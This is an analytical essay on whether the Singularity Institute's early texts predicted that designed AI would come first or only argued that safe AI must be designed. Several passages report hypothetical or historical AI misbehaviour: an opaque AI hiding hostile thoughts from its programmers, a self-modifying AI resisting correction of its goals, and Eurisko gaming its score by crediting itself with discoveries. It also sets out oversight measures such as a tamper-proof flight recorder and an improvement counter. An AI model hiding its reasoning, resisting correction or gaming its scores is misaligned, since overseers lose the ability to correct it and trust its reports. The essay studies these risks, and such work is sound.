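# Did the Singularity Institute predict that designed AI would come first, or only that safe AI must be designed?

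## The claims that have to be told apart

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its main author, founded it in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the development of AI. (Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short author profile, calls him a co-founder and dates the founding to 2001.) Yudkowsky then came to believe that future AI systems could become far more intelligent than people and endanger them, and from 2005 the institute worked on those risks in Silicon Valley. In January 2013 it took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

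The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that got their abilities from training on data, and nobody designed them in detail. This has led to a long argument about what the institute's early texts claimed. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, meaning that they had not yet succeeded, and he mocked people who still sold them as a revolutionary idea. Critics count the remark as a failed prediction because he expected little of the method that was about to succeed. Defenders answer that he was mocking the marketing and never denied that neural networks could work. They say his real objection was that nobody could understand their workings well enough to trust them with great power. They can point to a book chapter from the same year, which makes the remark look like part of a warning that came true. In it,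 Yudkowsky (2008) called neural networks opaque and described a nightmare in which the field ends up with mature, powerful techniques that combine into unsafe AI but cannot yield safe AI without redoing decades of work.

Both sides quote him correctly. They disagree about which claim he was making, and at least four are in play.

### Seed AI, Friendly AI and the rival methods

Yudkowsky defined a *seed AI* as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code" in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, his announcement of an early paper. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that it would do this repeatedly without human help and might start with very little intelligence. The idea depends on each improvement making the program better at finding the next one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and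 colleagues, traces this loop back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. A *hard takeoff*, which Yudkowsky later also called "foom", is a climb to far beyond human ability in only weeks or hours. Someone could be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about how it will be built.

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article, defines it mildly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is more demanding because it requires the benefit to last. It applies the term to AIs that make plans in the real world and to everything they might later become. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is not very clever, or only while it believes something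 false. A Friendly seed AI has to keep its goals every time it is rewritten, so the way it is built matters.

Three methods come up again and again in the texts.

- A *neural network* passes numbers through many simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical weight, and today a training procedure adjusts the weights, bit by bit, until the outputs fit the data. The makers can print out every weight and still be unable to say how the network reaches an answer. A system that works although its makers cannot read off how it does so is an *opaque system*.
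- In *evolutionary programming* the computer varies candidate programs at random and keeps the ones that score best on some test. Yudkowsky complained that the surviving code does what its makers asked most of the time, in the circumstances they tested, and may do something else on the side.
- *Symbolic AI* consists of symbols, facts and rules that people write by hand. The best-known example is Cyc. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains, Cyc stores a belief such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a link between an entry for Bob and an entry for engineer, and an inference engine then draws chains of conclusions from millions of such statements.

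### The forecast and the safety requirement

The *forecast* is the claim that the first general AI (an AI that can handle roughly the same range of problems as people) would be one whose workings its programmers had designed and understood. It would be refuted if the first general AI were an opaque system. People still disagree about whether any existing system is a general AI, so for now the evidence is indirect and concerns which kind of system has come closest. Opaque systems have, so the forecast is doing badly. How badly depends on the confidence behind it. Someone who gave designed AI a 95 per cent chance of coming first has far more to explain than someone who gave it 55 per cent.

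The *safety requirement* is the claim that only an AI designed to be understood could be made reliably safe, whichever kind comes first. Impressive neural networks are not evidence against this claim, because it concerns safety rather than capability. An opaque system would be a counterexample if it were powerful enough to be dangerous and people had good grounds to rely on its safety. A few years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of that safety. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered it prudent to assume that an AI with opaque thinking could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. The requirement could also be partly wrong. If researchers learned to read a network thoroughly after training it, safety might still require understanding the AI but not designing it.

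Neither claim implies the other. Someone can believe that only designed AI is safe and still fear that opaque AI will arrive first. That fear is a good reason to stress that safe AI must be designed. Someone can also expect designed AI to come first, because design seems the better way to build things, without seeing any special danger in opaque AI.

So the success of neural networks undermines the forecast that designed AI would come first, but does not affect the claim that safe AI must be designed. This helps the defenders less than it may seem to, because "a warning that came true" combines two claims. Opaque methods did come to lead the field, as the 2008 chapter warned they might, but their success does not show that they cannot be made safe, which was the other half of the warning.

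A warning also does not show how likely its author thought the danger was. In 2001 Yudkowsky compared an AI that controls a city's traffic with one that has power over humanity's whole future. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of the second should matter as much as certainty of the first. He did not take the arithmetic literally, but he still concluded that preparations should depend on the stakes as well as the odds. Someone who reasons this way will warn about dangers he considers improbable. To credit him with a correct prediction, his defenders need a sentence in which he said that opaque AI was likely to come first.

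### Two claims that blur the difference

The *understanding claim* is that people who do not understand intelligence are unlikely to succeed in building it, safe or not. It is easy to mistake for either of the other two claims. It resembles the safety requirement because both imply that researchers should understand what they are making. But the understanding claim is about whether the AI will work at all, so building a general AI without knowing how intelligence works would be direct evidence against it, and each large step in that direction is some evidence.

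Defenders reply that a training procedure, rather than people, really builds today's systems, and that it needs enormous amounts of data and computing power to make up for nobody knowing what to write. On that view, building AI without understanding it is possible but wasteful, which is close to what Yudkowsky had said. But "wasteful" is a much weaker claim than "unlikely to succeed", and a reader told only that the opaque route was wasteful would have had no reason to expect it to fail.

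The understanding claim makes the forecast more plausible but does not imply it. Suppose that in any decade opaque methods have a 2 per cent chance of producing a general AI and design has a 1 per cent chance. The understanding claim is then true, since people without understanding are very unlikely to succeed, yet the opaque kind is about twice as likely to come first. The forecast also requires design to have the better chance, and an author who thinks opaque methods are unlikely to work may think the same of design. A person who is quite sure that opaque methods will never work also has little reason to fear them, so every text in which Yudkowsky did fear them is a reason to doubt that he held the understanding claim in its strongest form at the time.

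The *plan* is the institute's stated intention to build a seed AI itself. The institute clearly had such a plan, since according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it openly sought funds on its website in 2006 to create a self-improving AI. An intention is neither true nor false, so no discovery about neural networks could refute it, though documents could show that the institute did not mean it or gave it up. But the belief behind the plan can be false. People who set out to build something normally think they have a real chance of succeeding, and if they never get close, that is evidence that they overestimated their chances.

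A plan to build something first is not a forecast, because it contains no estimate of what everyone else will do. Someone might give his own project a 10 per cent chance of being first, other designed projects 20 per cent and opaque ones 70 per cent, and still start work, with the 70 per cent as his reason to hurry. The institute's conduct suggests that it took rivals seriously. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky reported that the institute had launched a Friendly AI project and was also trying to persuade other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. Persuading them makes little sense unless one of them might get there first. But it does not show which method he expected them to use, so it does not tell us whether he predicted that designed AI would come first.

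### A designed AI can learn its knowledge

Some of the argument comes from confusion over the word "designed". A designed AI is one whose *architecture* people have worked out, so that they can say what each part does. It may still learn its *knowledge* for itself. Yudkowsky rejected Cyc, whose builders wrote down its knowledge by hand, and he did so at length in his later debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Defenders sometimes cite this as evidence that he never expected designed AI to come first, but it shows only that he rejected writing an AI's knowledge by hand.

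In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished content from architecture, using the brain as an example. Human genes hold a limited amount of information for wiring up the hippocampus, a brain region that then records a lifetime of memories. He wrote that content is open-ended, while architecture is bounded and often a matter of design. On that view, it is sensible to design the architecture that acquires the content but hopeless to type the content in.

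A simple spam filter is both learned and readable. It counts how often each word appears in junk mail and in ordinary mail, then combines the counts using a rule from probability theory. The filter collects the counts itself, and anyone can look up what a given number stands for. With speech or photographs, the tables of numbers get larger and it becomes harder to tell what each number means. One disagreement in this dispute is whether a learning system can stay readable at the scale of general intelligence.

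A neural network can be designed or opaque. Yudkowsky once described with approval a robot that ran on a network of about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation. Its builders knew how it worked, so it counts as designed. Engineers also choose the layout of a large modern network and can state exactly what arithmetic each layer performs. But that network is still opaque, because training set the weights that determine its behavior, and the engineers cannot interpret them. Someone who rejected Cyc could therefore expect either designed or opaque AI.

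### A test for single sentences

The four claims share so much vocabulary that it helps to classify the texts one sentence at a time. A sentence may be a statement of a probability or a default scenario, a condition for safety, a criticism of a rival method, or a statement of intent. Four made-up sentences show the difference.

- "The first machine to match a human being will most likely be one that its programmers understand." This gives a probability, and it is the forecast. A plain "will", or a scenario that the author treats as the expected one, would do the same job with less precision.
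- "Nobody should let an AI rewrite itself if they cannot read its goals." This is a condition for safety. It would be just as true or false in a world full of unreadable AIs.
- "Wiring up more and more simulated neurons and waiting for a mind to appear is no substitute for a theory." This criticises a rival method. It leans towards the understanding claim, but it contains no date, no odds and no comparison with the chances of any other method.
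- "We mean to have a working seed AI within ten years." This is an intention, with some confidence behind it about the speaker's own work.

Criticism of an AI method is the hardest to classify, because the same complaint can support either claim. Asking whether the author would still object if the method worked usually settles which one it supports. Someone who objects to neural networks because their goals are hidden would object more urgently if the networks worked, while someone who objects that they will never produce a mind would have to drop the objection.

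Some sentences remain hard to classify. "You will not get there with neural networks" is a prediction about all AI if "there" means general intelligence, but a condition for safety if it means Friendly AI. The institute wanted a machine that was both generally intelligent and Friendly, so an author writing for it could easily leave the difference unstated. Sometimes the surrounding paragraph makes the meaning clear. If it doesn't, neither side should count the sentence as evidence.

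## 1996 to 2001: the plan to write the first AI

Yudkowsky had a plan for building an AI before the Singularity Institute existed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies, money and people needed to create a mind smarter than any human, an event he called the Singularity. He also proposed founding a Singularity Institute to organise the work. He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course.

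Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman mind to exist before nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), which he expected to lead to wars that could wipe out humanity. He estimated that if the world carried on at its current rate and nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040. He thought a determined effort could speed AI up enough to arrive before nanotechnology, so he set a target of 2010 for a seed AI, or preferably 2005. He called this a probable deadline and "not the most likely date".

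### From hand-written code to self-improvement

Yudkowsky modeled his plan on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko used rules of thumb, and it could apply them to improving its own rules. Yudkowsky considered it the only attempt anyone had made to design a whole mind. He wanted to match and then surpass it with a core program called Aicore, which volunteers would help write in public, as they had with the Linux operating system.

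Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning and analyzing causes, and programmers would write separate modules for particular subjects. For a module on a company's cash flow, they would decide how the program stores payments and write short routines to detect simple facts about them. Aicore would connect those facts to its goals and work out what to do. People were supposed to see immediately what each routine in the first version meant, so that version would have been a designed AI in the ordinary sense.

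The most important module dealt with program code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have no innate sense for code as they have for sight. An AI with such a sense would save companies money, which would pay for its development, and it could eventually work on itself. He planned the handover in stages:

1. People write the core and the first modules. The program improves its rules of thumb, as Eurisko did, but cannot take up a new subject by itself or redesign its architecture.
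2. Copies of the program around the world share the rules and routines they discover.
3. The program learns to translate between programming languages and the machine code that computers run. It can then read every part of itself and rewrite itself to run faster. Yudkowsky expected a superbly optimised program from this, but no fundamentally new design.
4. The program learns how its modules fit together, which programmers had previously specified by hand.
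5. A research team turns the result into a full seed AI, called Elisson. They explain every part to it, including the reasoning behind the design, in a form it can use to redesign itself.

Yudkowsky thought the last stage would carry the AI quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. In a 1999 mailing-list post, he expected the cycle of redesign to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

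He soon dropped much of this scheme. After the institute started in July 2000, he added a note to the *Plan* saying that a better understanding of seed AI might let a team build one with fewer resources. A private team would now do the work in three stages, without an open-source project and perhaps without an AI industry to support it.

Yudkowsky set out the better understanding in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design paper he had first published in 1998 and then rewritten. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the new version to a mailing list in May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". A later version called itself "the first serious attempt" to design an AI that could become smarter than people, according to Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his forecasts.

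Yudkowsky (2001) set out the steps most clearly in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message about another of his design papers, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The first steps were to get the parts working separately and then together, in a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the system until the thought occurred, but they would use only general machinery and write no code specially for that thought.

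The system would next learn to form concepts. The programmers would hand-code a symbol for "three billiard balls", which the system could use to recognise such a group and recall an example. Then they would delete the symbol and see whether the system could form it again, at first with their guidance and later alone, in a simulated world where the idea was useful. After that it would have to form "three" and eventually "number", which he expected to be extremely difficult. Its thoughts would develop similarly, from fixed templates with a few blanks to combinations as free as grammatical sentences. He guessed that it could learn noughts and crosses about halfway through.

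At first the system would modify itself only by using rules of thumb to improve other rules of thumb. In the second stage it would apply its general intelligence to its own design and replace the programmers' code with machine code it had written. Yudkowsky insisted that the structure needed to keep it Friendly had to be complete by then. In the third stage the programmers would mostly teach the system, bringing its skills, especially at design, up to human level.

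He did not claim to know when the system would stop needing its programmers. He thought a hard takeoff was most likely once the system had a humanlike intelligence but was still well short of a human's ability. For safety, he wanted people to assume that one could begin even in the first stage. He believed he knew enough to cause a hard takeoff, but he did not know how much of that knowledge was necessary, so an AI might take off before its programmers had added everything they had planned.

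### Flare, a language for seed AI

Yudkowsky wanted a new programming language for this work, called Flare. It would use XML, a text format that makes it easy to label anything, to store programs, their data and their state while running. He believed that people also think by noting facts about things, so programmers would find Flare closer to their own way of thinking. Flare would also help an AI read code, because the AI could label each piece with what it had worked out about it. The first version of Aicore could use Python, but he argued that a seed AI would need Flare to understand and rewrite itself fully.

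Yudkowsky made large claims for Flare, a programming language that did not yet exist. He wrote that AI and Flare together would make programming dramatically easier, and that Flare would eventually "eat the entire software industry". At the time he had half a megabyte of notes and no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", meaning promoting software that nobody has written. The project's documentation was just as confident in 2001. Garfinkel quotes its foreword, in which Flare is expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. In August of that year Yudkowsky still called Flare necessary, but he stressed that it would not determine the shape of the AI.

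The Flare programming language shows how literally the institute meant to *write* an AI, because the institute expected a better way of writing code to remove a major obstacle. A language that made code easier to label would do little to explain the weights of a large neural network.

### The rival methods

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the AI research of his time. The *Plan* says that the field's founders had small teams and feeble computers, so they adopted theories that promised intelligence from very little. He thought these theories still crippled AI, and he hoped to find the talent he needed among cognitive scientists and programmers instead. He made exceptions for a few projects, including David Marr's work on vision, but thought that all of them except Eurisko had captured only one aspect of a mind.

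He wrote that creating a seed AI was not a matter of combining a few simple principles with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. It would take a "tremendous amount" of original coding and architectural design. The knowledge recipe fits Cyc, and the hardware recipe fits the hopes of many neural-network researchers, although he did not single them out in that passage. Together, the two recipes are uncomfortably close to how people made today's leading systems, by applying fairly simple training methods to enormous amounts of computing power and data.

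Yudkowsky's own design also used symbols, and at least one reader thought it was too close to the symbolic AI he criticised. The reader accused him of nearly committing the "suggestively-named Lisp token" fallacy, which Yudkowsky himself had argued against. A programmer commits it by giving a symbol an English name in Lisp, a language long popular in AI, and assuming that the program now understands the word. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* that his design had four layers of behaviour above the code. Some of that behaviour would be deliberate and some emergent, and none of it would simply copy the layer below. So even his designed AI would do things that nobody had written down in advance.

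He was more open to evolution and brute force. Evolutionary design was one of the abilities he listed for Aicore. In case nanotechnology came first, he also wanted people to prepare a seed AI that could run on the far more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through many more possibilities. He gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. By his figures, it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. He did not know whether the same approach could reach human intelligence, but he thought the evolution of humans made it "worth a shot". He therefore did not firmly believe that AI was impossible without understanding intelligence.

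There is also a reason to avoid neural networks in a *seed* AI even if they work. A later LessWrong entry explains that self-improvement may be much harder for neural networks and evolutionary algorithms than for a program with access to its own source code. That is a good reason to choose another method for a program meant to rewrite itself, but it doesn't make it less likely that someone else will build a general AI from a neural network that cannot rewrite itself.

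### "Probably around 2008 or 2010"

The forecast that critics quote most often gives a range of 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and circulates in two wordings. Garfinkel dates it to 2001 and quotes a version in which a "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity" in that period. The entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, gives a version in which Yudkowsky guesses when "our final stage of seed AI, going critical" would occur.

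The archive's version is the less reliable of the two. It credits the sentence to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* and cites Garfinkel's post as its source, but the post words the sentence differently and doesn't attribute it to that text. The original wording is still uncertain. The difference affects which event Yudkowsky was dating, since an AI could begin to improve itself rapidly some time before it overtook people, though that gap would be short in a hard takeoff.

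Both versions are about the institute's own AI. The archived version contains the word "our", and Garfinkel takes the sentence to be about Yudkowsky's small team. So it is a forecast of when one project would succeed, and it was wrong. It goes further than the *Plan*, where Yudkowsky had offered 2010 as a deadline and called all his development times "wild guesses". He had allowed about four years for the first version of Aicore to gain a substantial number of users and six more for everything else.

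The date is also evidence of who Yudkowsky expected to be first. The *Plan* estimated that AI would arrive around 2020 if nobody made a special effort. If he still believed that in 2001, he expected his own project to beat the rest of the world by about ten years. His project was to build a designed AI, so he would also have expected the first general AI to be a designed one. This is the best evidence for the forecast in these early texts, but it combines estimates from two documents and depends on his confidence in his own team. Someone could share that confidence without thinking that neural networks were bound to fail.

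### Whether other routes would lose

Yudkowsky predicted that some alternatives to AI would not reach superhuman intelligence first. He called it basically impossible for uploading to arrive before nanotechnology. But he gave no separate odds for neural networks, evolution or symbolic AI, and his estimate of 2020 was for AI of any kind.

His wording suggests that he took it for granted that AI would be designed. He wrote that if humanity survived, then given enough time "someone will code an AI". That phrase is weak evidence on its own, since people also write code to train a neural network. But he also claimed that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to develop. He expected somebody to build an AI and believed that building one took a vast amount of design, which together imply that designed AI would come first. He seems to have assumed this, rather than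 predicted it after weighing the alternatives.

The safety requirement is hard to find in the *Plan*. Yudkowsky wanted precautions in the goal system before the AI became capable of running away, but he also wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got. He argued for design because minds are complicated. By the sentence test this is a claim about what works, since he would have had to drop it if a simple method had produced a mind. Defenders who read all his early remarks about design as warnings about safety are wrong about this text. Their reading fits the milestones of August 2001 better, because there he made Friendliness a condition for letting the system rewrite itself in machine code.

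In a note added to the *Plan* after July 2000, he wrote that the original strategy of building an AI industry around Aicore would still be a valid fallback if seed AI proved "less tractable than expected". He was allowing for the possibility that a small team would not be enough, but the fallback was still a way to build a designed AI, on a larger scale and more slowly. Elsewhere in the *Plan* he allowed that Elisson might fail and that other AI projects might benefit from the same industry, again without saying what methods those projects might use.

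### The disavowal

Yudkowsky later disavowed all his work from before 2003, as Garfinkel reports, and wrote about the mistakes behind it. His main criticism of his plans to build an AI was that they overlooked how difficult and important it would be to make the AI safe. In early 2002, for example, he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and only 10 per cent into making it Friendly (Yudkowsky 2002, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*).

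Critics and defenders disagree about how much Yudkowsky's disavowal covers. Boys Who Cried AI asserts that he publicly cited this class of prediction as an error, but gives no supporting quotation. Garfinkel reread Yudkowsky's account of his early mistakes and found no acknowledgement that he had been overconfident about dates or about his insight into AI. The reasons Garfinkel reports for Yudkowsky's loss of trust in a plan to build an AI as fast as possible all concern safety, which leaves open whether he still expected the first AI to be designed.

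## 2001: what "Creating Friendly AI" assumed about design and opacity

*Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's book-length work on safety, grew out of its plans for building an AI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled that he had stopped work on his design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in September 2000 to write a "small subpaper" on making such an AI benevolent. By April 2001 the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. He released the finished version on 15 June as background to the institute's *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a set of recommendations for developers of such systems.

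Critics and defenders can both quote "Creating Friendly AI" because Yudkowsky described both what he expected to happen and what a careful designer should prepare for, and these often differed.

### The default scenario

In a short section on seed AI, Yudkowsky described an extremely powerful AI emerging from an "ultrarapid takeoff". He thought this was "actually the most likely scenario" as well as the one with the highest stakes. In the scenario he treated as the default, a single seed AI, "designed for self-improvement", becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology and other extreme technologies as fast as physical processes allow.

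These are forecasts by the sentence test, but he did not support every part equally. He explicitly called the speed most likely. The prediction of a single AI follows from the speed, because an AI that improved that fast could gain nearly absolute physical power over the world before a second one appeared. He mentioned design only in describing the AI, and did not argue in this passage that a designed AI would arrive before an evolved program or a trained network.

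The word "designed" also gives the forecast little support here, because it describes only what the AI is for, and people could train an opaque network for the purpose of improving itself. But his reasons for expecting speed depend on architecture. He wrote later in the book that when a hard takeoff becomes possible depends only on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own source code. That fits readable code better than trained weights. Most of this passage is about speed, but it assumes a designed AI, as the *Plan* had two years earlier.

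Much later in the book, Yudkowsky considered what would follow if superhuman intelligence first came from AI, "as seems both likely and desirable". The phrase combines a forecast with a preference. He was comparing AI with other routes beyond human intelligence, such as uploading, so it is not a forecast of whether designed or opaque AI would come first. In the same sentence, he made the AI's Friendliness a separate condition.

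He went a little further soon afterwards, writing that humanity's future would "very probably" fall into the hands of a self-modifying AI because that was the easiest path to superhuman intelligence. This prediction excludes a network that cannot alter itself, but it allows for an evolved program that nobody understands and that later learns to rewrite its own code. He wrote only that the AI would "hopefully" be a Friendly one.

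### Assuming the worst

Much of what Yudkowsky wrote about opacity in 2001 appears in two tables of "conservative" assumptions, and he used that word as an engineer would. When a toll bridge is planned, its owners make a conservative revenue forecast by assuming half the expected traffic, while its engineers are conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks.

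The same reasoning applies to dates. According to *What is Friendly AI?*, a conservative forecaster would expect AI in thirty years, but a conservative Friendliness researcher would assume that the world will need Friendly AI in five. The institute believed that people could create true AI in ten years, and admitted that this was not a conservative estimate.

A conservative assumption in the tables is therefore a condition the design has to handle, whether or not Yudkowsky expected it. The comparison below sets five of these assumptions beside his expectations from the same part of the book.

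| Subject | Easier assumption | Conservative assumption | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours | The conservative case |
| Hardware | Ordinary processors working in step | Irregular parallel chips, or untrusted machines across the Internet | The easier case, at least at first |
| Number of AIs | One | Many, with different goals, perhaps evolving | The easier case, as his default |
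| The AI's thinking | People can observe it | It is opaque, and the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts | No estimate |
| The AI's access to its own goals | It cannot fully rewrite them | It understands them and can change them at will | The conservative case, since he expected a seed AI |

He expected the conservative case in some rows and the easier case in others, so the conservative assumptions are not a list of predictions. When he also thought an assumption was likely, as with the hard takeoff, he said so separately. The entry on opaque thinking shows that opacity worried him in 2001, but it doesn't show that he expected opaque AI to come first.

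In that entry, Yudkowsky was also warning designers of every kind, including his own team and not just people building neural networks, not to count on seeing what their AI was thinking. Eurisko, the program behind his early plan, consisted of ordinary program code, yet it had already given its makers this kind of trouble. One of the rules it invented quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat's team could not at first understand why. They watched the rule and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

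Yudkowsky responded by making safety depend mainly on what the AI wanted. He divided the problem into content, the knowledge of which actions are friendly; acquisition, the ability to learn that knowledge; and structure, whatever makes the AI want to learn it. People had to design the structure, but an AI with an excellent structure might learn the content by asking its programmers about hypothetical cases and generalising from their answers, even if they answered on gut instinct.

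He also wanted the AI to help keep its thoughts visible. It should follow a rule against concealing its actions or thoughts from its programmers, and understand why the rule existed. If a future version of the AI felt justified in hiding something, it would more probably be broken than right. As a backup, he proposed a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof log of every input to the machine and its exact timing. People could use the log to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. They could then take unlimited time, and use tools invented years later, to look for the moment when the AI decided to hide its intentions.

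The recorder had to start with the first AI that passed anything on to later ones, "especially concepts, memories, neural networks, or other non-human-readable material". Yudkowsky thus allowed that a designed AI might have parts, including neural networks, that people could not read.

This safety requirement is milder than the one he would state in 2006. People had to design the AI's goal system and understand why it would last, but he aimed for a system that would stay safe even if its designers could not see its thinking. He also didn't treat every conservative assumption as a strict condition, because he warned that a designer can always assume so many difficulties that the problem becomes impossible.

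### Why a neural network could be the easier case

The tables also include "self-opaque neural nets", meaning networks that cannot inspect their own workings. Yudkowsky put them among the *easier* assumptions, next to "persistent training" and "mental inertia".

The reason is how such a system stores what it has learned. Yudkowsky used a thermostat in his glossary to explain the difference between procedural and declarative knowledge. One program turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It keeps the room at about 73, but the number 73 may appear nowhere in its code, so its knowledge of the right temperature is procedural. Another program looks up a target temperature of 73 and acts on it. Its knowledge of the target is declarative, so an intelligent program could find the number, reason about it and change it.

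Suppose that programmers train a self-opaque network to be kind. The kindness is somewhere in the weights, much as the 73 degrees is somewhere in the first program. The network cannot find the kindness, so it cannot remove it, and it lacks the skill to resist further training. Its programmers can change its behaviour without giving it a reason.

A mature seed AI can inspect all its goals. If the programmers gave it a habit that its other goals do not justify, it may drop the habit the next time it rewrites itself. It may also defend a goal that they want to change. *What is Friendly AI?* uses the example of a self-modifying AI whose absolute goal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, the AI will resist any change to that goal, because it can predict that its altered self would paint the cars red.

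A neural network can therefore be hard to make safe because people cannot understand its workings, and easier to make safe because it cannot understand them either. In these tables, Yudkowsky worried a good deal about an AI that understood itself too well for a crude safeguard to hold. That worry applies most to seed AI, the kind he meant to build. Defenders who say he has steadily warned against neural networks since 2001 have to explain why he listed them here as the convenient case.

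### Evolution might get there first

Yudkowsky compared the chances of designed and undesigned AI in a section devoted to evolution. Earlier, beside the tables, he had raised a safety objection to proposals for developing varied populations of AIs that would interact socially and evolve. He thought this approach would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult", whether or not it was the most efficient way to develop AI. That is a weaker claim than saying it would make Friendliness impossible.

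He also considered evolution a poor method. He described natural evolution as design and testing without an intelligent designer. It makes changes blindly, responds only to immediate effects and has to test a whole organism at a time. It succeeds because billions of blind changes can often beat a few dozen rounds of human design.

A seed AI could choose how much thought to put into each change. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computing power and each test uses 10. It can use 990 units to think up one excellent change, use 90 units on each of ten changes, or test a hundred blind changes without thinking. Yudkowsky expected thought to work better than blind testing for everything except very small pieces of code, so only an infant AI would have much use for evolution.

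Yet he thought that evolution might work. He imagined copying a basic AI many times, altering the copies at random and keeping the ones that played the best chess. He wrote that even this might produce a superintelligence, though probably not a Friendly one, given something like 10²⁵ operations a second. That speed is ten billion times that of the supercomputer IBM then planned for 2005. Nobody in this example needs to understand intelligence, which is further evidence that he did not hold the strongest form of the understanding claim.

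At the end of the section, Yudkowsky made his most direct comparison of which kind of AI would come first. He thought that with equal computing power, a "fully-baked" project would probably succeed before one with a half-finished theory, but that "all else rarely is equal". Evolution was popular among academics, and evolutionary projects might get ten times the money and hardware of their nearest rivals, which could outweigh what he regarded as their less intelligent researchers. He called evolution a tool for turning brute computing power into intelligence, and thought that with enough of that power, a project might not need a complete theory.

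Events have not directly tested this conditional forecast. No designed-AI project has had a budget like that of a leading neural-network company, so we cannot say which approach would have won on equal terms. The actual outcome is much closer to the exception he allowed for, in which people with an incomplete theory have far more hardware. He deserves some credit for seeing this possibility, but he called it possible, not probable, and associated it with evolution's random changes rather than the calculated adjustments that train a neural network.

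He also treated safety as a matter of degree. He could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. Directed evolution, in which people or an AI steer the process, might work but would be substantially less safe than self-modification. He thought it would "probably work out okay" if, among other things, the project started from a Friendly design, protected the goal system, evolved components instead of whole minds, and tested them for Friendliness. Those conditions still require much of the design work, so they soften the safety requirement without dropping it.

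### How computing power changes the odds

In his chapter on policy, Yudkowsky gave a more general account of who would build the first AI. He pictured a falling line that stood for how intelligent researchers would have to be to create AI. In 2001 the line was far above human level, but each increase in computing power lowered it. Beneath it stood a row of peaks, which represented the best current AI projects, and AI would arrive when the line touched the highest peak. People usually pictured a rising curve of computing power instead, which would produce AI when it reached the power of a human brain.

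If that happens early, the ablest team builds the first AI, but if it happens later, any good hacker might be able to. Yudkowsky thought people might even create an AI by accident, given a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain or a global network a million times as powerful. But more hardware would not make it easier to invent a theory of Friendliness, so he expected that building an AI would eventually take much less genius than making it Friendly.

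On this account, the kind of AI that comes first depends partly on the date. The institute hoped for true AI within ten years, early enough that the best researchers would get there first. Every year of delay improves the odds for people with plenty of hardware and little theory. The leading systems of 2026 arrived much later than the institute had hoped, and their makers used far more computing power than anyone had in 2001. A reader who accepted Yudkowsky's argument but expected AI in the 2020s could have made a different forecast, though Yudkowsky kept a designed seed AI as his default.

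He also estimated that Friendliness would take at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless project would gain little by ignoring it. But this held only if computing power was adequate for AI and not enormously greater than necessary. With a huge surplus, directed evolution would become at least as powerful as intelligent design, and Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort. A project that "cheated" by ignoring Friendliness would then finish first. He thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were in that situation, but not if a hundred were.

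This fits badly with an answer in the book's FAQ. Asked whether AI requires evolution, Yudkowsky replied "In a word, no" and called even directed evolution less powerful than self-improvement, with no exception for abundant hardware. He added that he did not think the institute's project would ever need it, though that remark concerns only the institute's own plan.

Yudkowsky suggested a simple improvement counter for projects that might set off a takeoff unintentionally. If a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day and suddenly makes 50,000, it should alert its programmers and stop improving. He recommended this for every self-improving system, however primitive. The counter offers some protection even when the programmers do not understand how their system works, but he called it only a makeshift safeguard.

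### Hibbard's objection

The *Guidelines* reflected the same view of AI as the book. Several recommendations concern how an AI should treat its "supergoals", the goals it pursues for their own sake, and how it should interpret its programmers' intentions. This advice suits a system that can represent and revise its goals. Since the institute hoped that other projects would adopt Friendly AI, it seems to have assumed that its serious rivals would also build designed AI.

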